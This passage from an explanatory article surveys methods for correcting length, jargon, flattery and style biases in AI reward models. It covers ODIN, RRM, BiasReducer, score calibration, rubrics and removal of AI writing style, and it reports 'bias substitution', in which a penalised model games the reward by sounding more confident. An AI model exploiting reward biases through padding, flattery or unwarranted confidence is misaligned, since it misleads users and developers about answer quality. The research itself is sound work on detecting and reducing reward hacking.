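| Lists and structure | 90% | About as often | +5 (−5 to 15) |
| Jargon | 48% | 21% | −17 (−31 to −3) |
| Vagueness | 61% | Much less often | −23 (−36 to −9) |
| Flattery | Slightly less often than people | About 50% | +4 (−11 to 19) |

On average, disagreement fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, but only the improvements for jargon and vagueness were clearly larger than chance.

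The result for jargon is the most relevant to fluency. In the reward models' training data, people chose the answer with jargon 54 percent of the time when the other answer had none. When the two answers were meant to have the same content, people chose the one with jargon only 21 percent of the time. Jargon probably accompanies something people value, such as detail, and the reward models learned to score jargon itself higher. People may have disliked the jargon because it made the text harder to read or seemed pretentious.

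### Separating quality from length inside the model

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, left the data alone and gave the reward model two outputs, Q for quality and L for length. In simplified form, training minimises:

loss = −log σ[(Q + L) of preferred answer − (Q + L) of rejected answer] + |corr(Q, length)| − corr(L, length) + |w_Q · w_L|

The first term trains the sum of the two outputs to predict people's choices. The second pushes the correlation between Q and length towards zero, and the third pushes L to follow length. The weights w_Q and w_L turn the model's internal representation of an answer into the two outputs, and the last term limits how much the outputs rely on the same information. After training, developers discard L and use Q as the reward.

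The correlation between reward and length fell to −0.03, while accuracy fell only slightly, from 70.1 to 69.2 percent. But when people had preferred the shorter answer, Q scored it higher only 45.4 percent of the time, compared with 39.3 percent for an ordinary reward model. These figures imply that Q still scored the longer answer higher in about 73 percent of pairs, although people preferred it in only 66 percent.

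A near-zero correlation between answer length and score across many questions can hide a preference for the longer of two answers to the same question. If questions that need long answers tend to have lower-scoring answers, the two effects can cancel out.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues compared ODIN with RRM by using each to train the same AI system.

| Reward model | MT-Bench score, out of 10 | AlpacaEval win rate | Win rate corrected for length | Average characters |
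|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.27 | 41.1% | 33.5% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 8.39 | 37.1% | 48.3% | 1,559 |
| RRM | 8.31 | 43.3% | 52.5% | 1,723 |

Both corrections made answers shorter and raised the length-corrected win rate. ODIN did slightly better on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, and RRM did better on AlpacaEval. AI judges graded both tests, so neither directly measures what people would prefer.

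### Editing a finished reward model

Retraining takes time and data, so several methods from 2026 edit a reward model that already exists. In its last step, a typical reward model multiplies a list of internal numbers, *h*, by a list of weights, *w*. The method of Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) in *BiasReducer* finds the direction *C* in which *h* tends to move as an answer becomes longer, more confident or more flattering. It then changes the weights:

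new w = w − λ × (w · C) / (C · C) × C

With λ = 1, moving *h* along *C* no longer affects the reward. Smaller values of λ remove only part of the effect. For each new set of answers, the method corrects up to several features, prioritising those that affect the scores most.

The researchers compared this with two kinds of retraining on five reward models. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

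| Test | No correction | Retraining based on RRM | Retraining on rewritten pairs | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 52.5 | 56.8 | 54.5 | 60.8 |
| Arena votes that conflict with style | 32.8 | 37.6 | 37.0 | 50.8 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 70.5 | 73.9 |

Another editing method, *SteerRM* (2026), suppresses internal features linked to style. It raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs by 7.3 points across six reward models.

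The wrong answer in a hard pair always has the more elaborate style, so these pairs favour any method that lowers a reward model's scores for elaborate style, even one that overcorrects. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found that existing corrections for length consistently did better on hard pairs but worse on pairs where the right answer had the more elaborate style.

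BiasReducer also selects its corrections without using data on which answers people preferred. It can detect that length strongly affects the scores, but not whether that effect reflects differences in quality.

### Adjusting the score

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount from an answer's reward for each character or token it contains. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) compares a penalty of 0.001 points per character with a method that adapts to the reward model. This method uses many scored answers to estimate the average reward at each length, then subtracts that average.

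Suppose one answer has 1,800 characters and a reward of 3.2, and another has 800 characters and a reward of 2.6. Suppose also that answers of about 1,800 characters average 2.9, and answers of about 800 characters average 2.5. (Only the size of the penalty comes from the study.)

| | Long answer's lead | Implied chance of preferring it |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 3.2 − 2.6 = 0.6 | 65% |
| Fixed penalty | 0.6 − 0.001 × 1,000 = −0.4 | 40% |
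| Subtracting the average for each length | 0.6 − (2.9 − 2.5) = 0.2 | 55% |

The fixed penalty reverses the result, while the other method only narrows the gap. The penalty is the same for every reward model, however strongly the model favours longer answers.

Subtracting the average assumes that long and short answers are equally good on average. If longer answers deserve 0.3 of the 0.4 points, the method should subtract only 0.1, leaving the long answer with a lead of 0.5. The scores alone aren't enough to determine how many of the 0.4 points longer answers deserve.

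Across 33 reward models, Huang and colleagues' method raised RewardBench scores by an average of 3.1 points. It handles 300,000 answers in about 30 seconds on one ordinary processor.

### Rewarding checkable answers and rubrics

Developers can also reward correctness instead of an overall impression. They can reward an AI system for matching the known answer to a maths problem, or for writing a program that passes tests. Bold text and a confident tone don't affect either check. Rewarding correctness worked better than rewarding approval in the study by Wen and colleagues, but the checks have to be thorough, since wrong programs can pass easy tests.

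Checking the final answer also does not score the rest of the text, so a reward model's bias toward lists can still determine which correct answer scores highest.

For the many questions that have no single correct answer, developers can write a rubric, a list of requirements that an AI judge checks one by one. A rubric for a question about a painkiller might require the maximum daily dose and a warning about alcohol. A well-written answer that omits the dose would lose a point, even if it seems complete.

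Style can affect the marks again if a requirement is vague, such as "explains the topic thoroughly", because the judge has to rely on an impression. Pombal and colleagues found that even precise requirements didn't guarantee fair marking when GPT-5 marked its own programs. Long answers also have more chances to meet a requirement, so a rubric that never deducts points for errors or padding can reward length. Developers could limit these problems by having a program check the requirements it can and having the judge quote the passage that meets each of the others.

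### Reducing the typical AI writing style

The methods so far try to stop training from rewarding style. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, instead tried to remove it from models after training. To find out where the style comes from, they first had models continue the openings of human-written essays, stories, articles and abstracts. They compared "base" models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that developers had trained further to be helpful assistants. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 98.5 percent of the assistants' texts but only 9.2 percent of the base models' texts, although machines had written both.

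The later training therefore adds most of what the detector recognises. This does not prove that reward models are responsible, because that training also includes imitating example answers.

The researchers then averaged each model's internal activity over 25 examples and subtracted the base model's average from the assistant's. Removing the resulting direction while the assistant wrote cut Pangram's detection rate by 73 to 98 percentage points in eight of eleven models. In two others, the rate changed by less than 6 points. Removing random directions did not have this effect.

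The researchers had used Pangram to choose which layer's direction to remove, which biases Pangram's results in the method's favour, but two other detectors also flagged every model's texts less often. The edited texts seemed relevant and coherent, and more varied in style. But the detectors don't measure readability or accuracy, and a text that looks less like AI writing is not necessarily better in either respect.

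### When a correction causes new problems

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with and without a length penalty. With the strongest penalty, answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens on average. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 56 to 41 percent, while the model's stated confidence rose from 80 to 84 percent. Training without the penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence.

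Features such as length and confidence are related, so penalizing one can lead training to exploit another, an effect that has been called bias substitution. Under a length penalty, for example, leaving out words of doubt shortens an answer and also raises its score if the reward model favors confident answers.

However, confidence rose much less than accuracy fell, so a shift towards confidence may be only part of the explanation. The penalty was also severe, at 8 points per 100 tokens. If a token has four characters, that is about twenty times the penalty in the worked example, although reward models use different scales.

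Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested the method of Huang and colleagues on AlpacaEval and a set of maths problems. On AlpacaEval, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04, but the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers to the same question. On the maths problems, all five reward models favoured longer answers. As with ODIN, a correlation across all questions had hidden length preferences within each question. Using the corrected scores to choose among several answers lowered maths accuracy by 3.6 points for one reward model.

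Researchers often test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, but training leads the AI system to write new ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on the fixed set alone can always tell whether a bias has been removed or has moved. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train at least two different AI systems, or to select their answers, and then measuring the answers' length, confidence and flattery as well as their correctness. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to show that a correction had removed a bias cleanly.

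*BiasReducer*, which appeared four months later, comes closer. Liu, Miao and colleagues trained two AI systems with an edited reward model. The systems' answers averaged 285 and 291 words, compared with 331 and 318 when trained with the unedited model. The answers also flattered users less, and an AI judge rated their quality about the same or better. But the main results don't include confidence, the feature that changed in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment.

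Rewriting answers carries a different risk, because it can change their content unnoticed. In one of Bharadwaj and colleagues' examples, the original sentence says that exercise helps the heart and muscles and reduces stress. The longer version adds that the exercise might be jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day, and that it lowers the hormone cortisol. Someone may prefer the longer version because of this added information. Srivastava and colleagues tried using paraphrases as ties but had the same worry, and settled on unrelated questions partly because these leave the answers unchanged.

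Corrections can also remove features that people want. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, people favored structured answers about as much as the reward models did, so there was little bias to correct. Retraining still weakened the reward models' preference for structure, because the answer with added structure always lost in the training data, as if structure were a fault rather than irrelevant. The retrained models disagreed with people more, though the increase could be due to chance. Developers can avoid this risk by first measuring how much people like a feature when the content stays the same.
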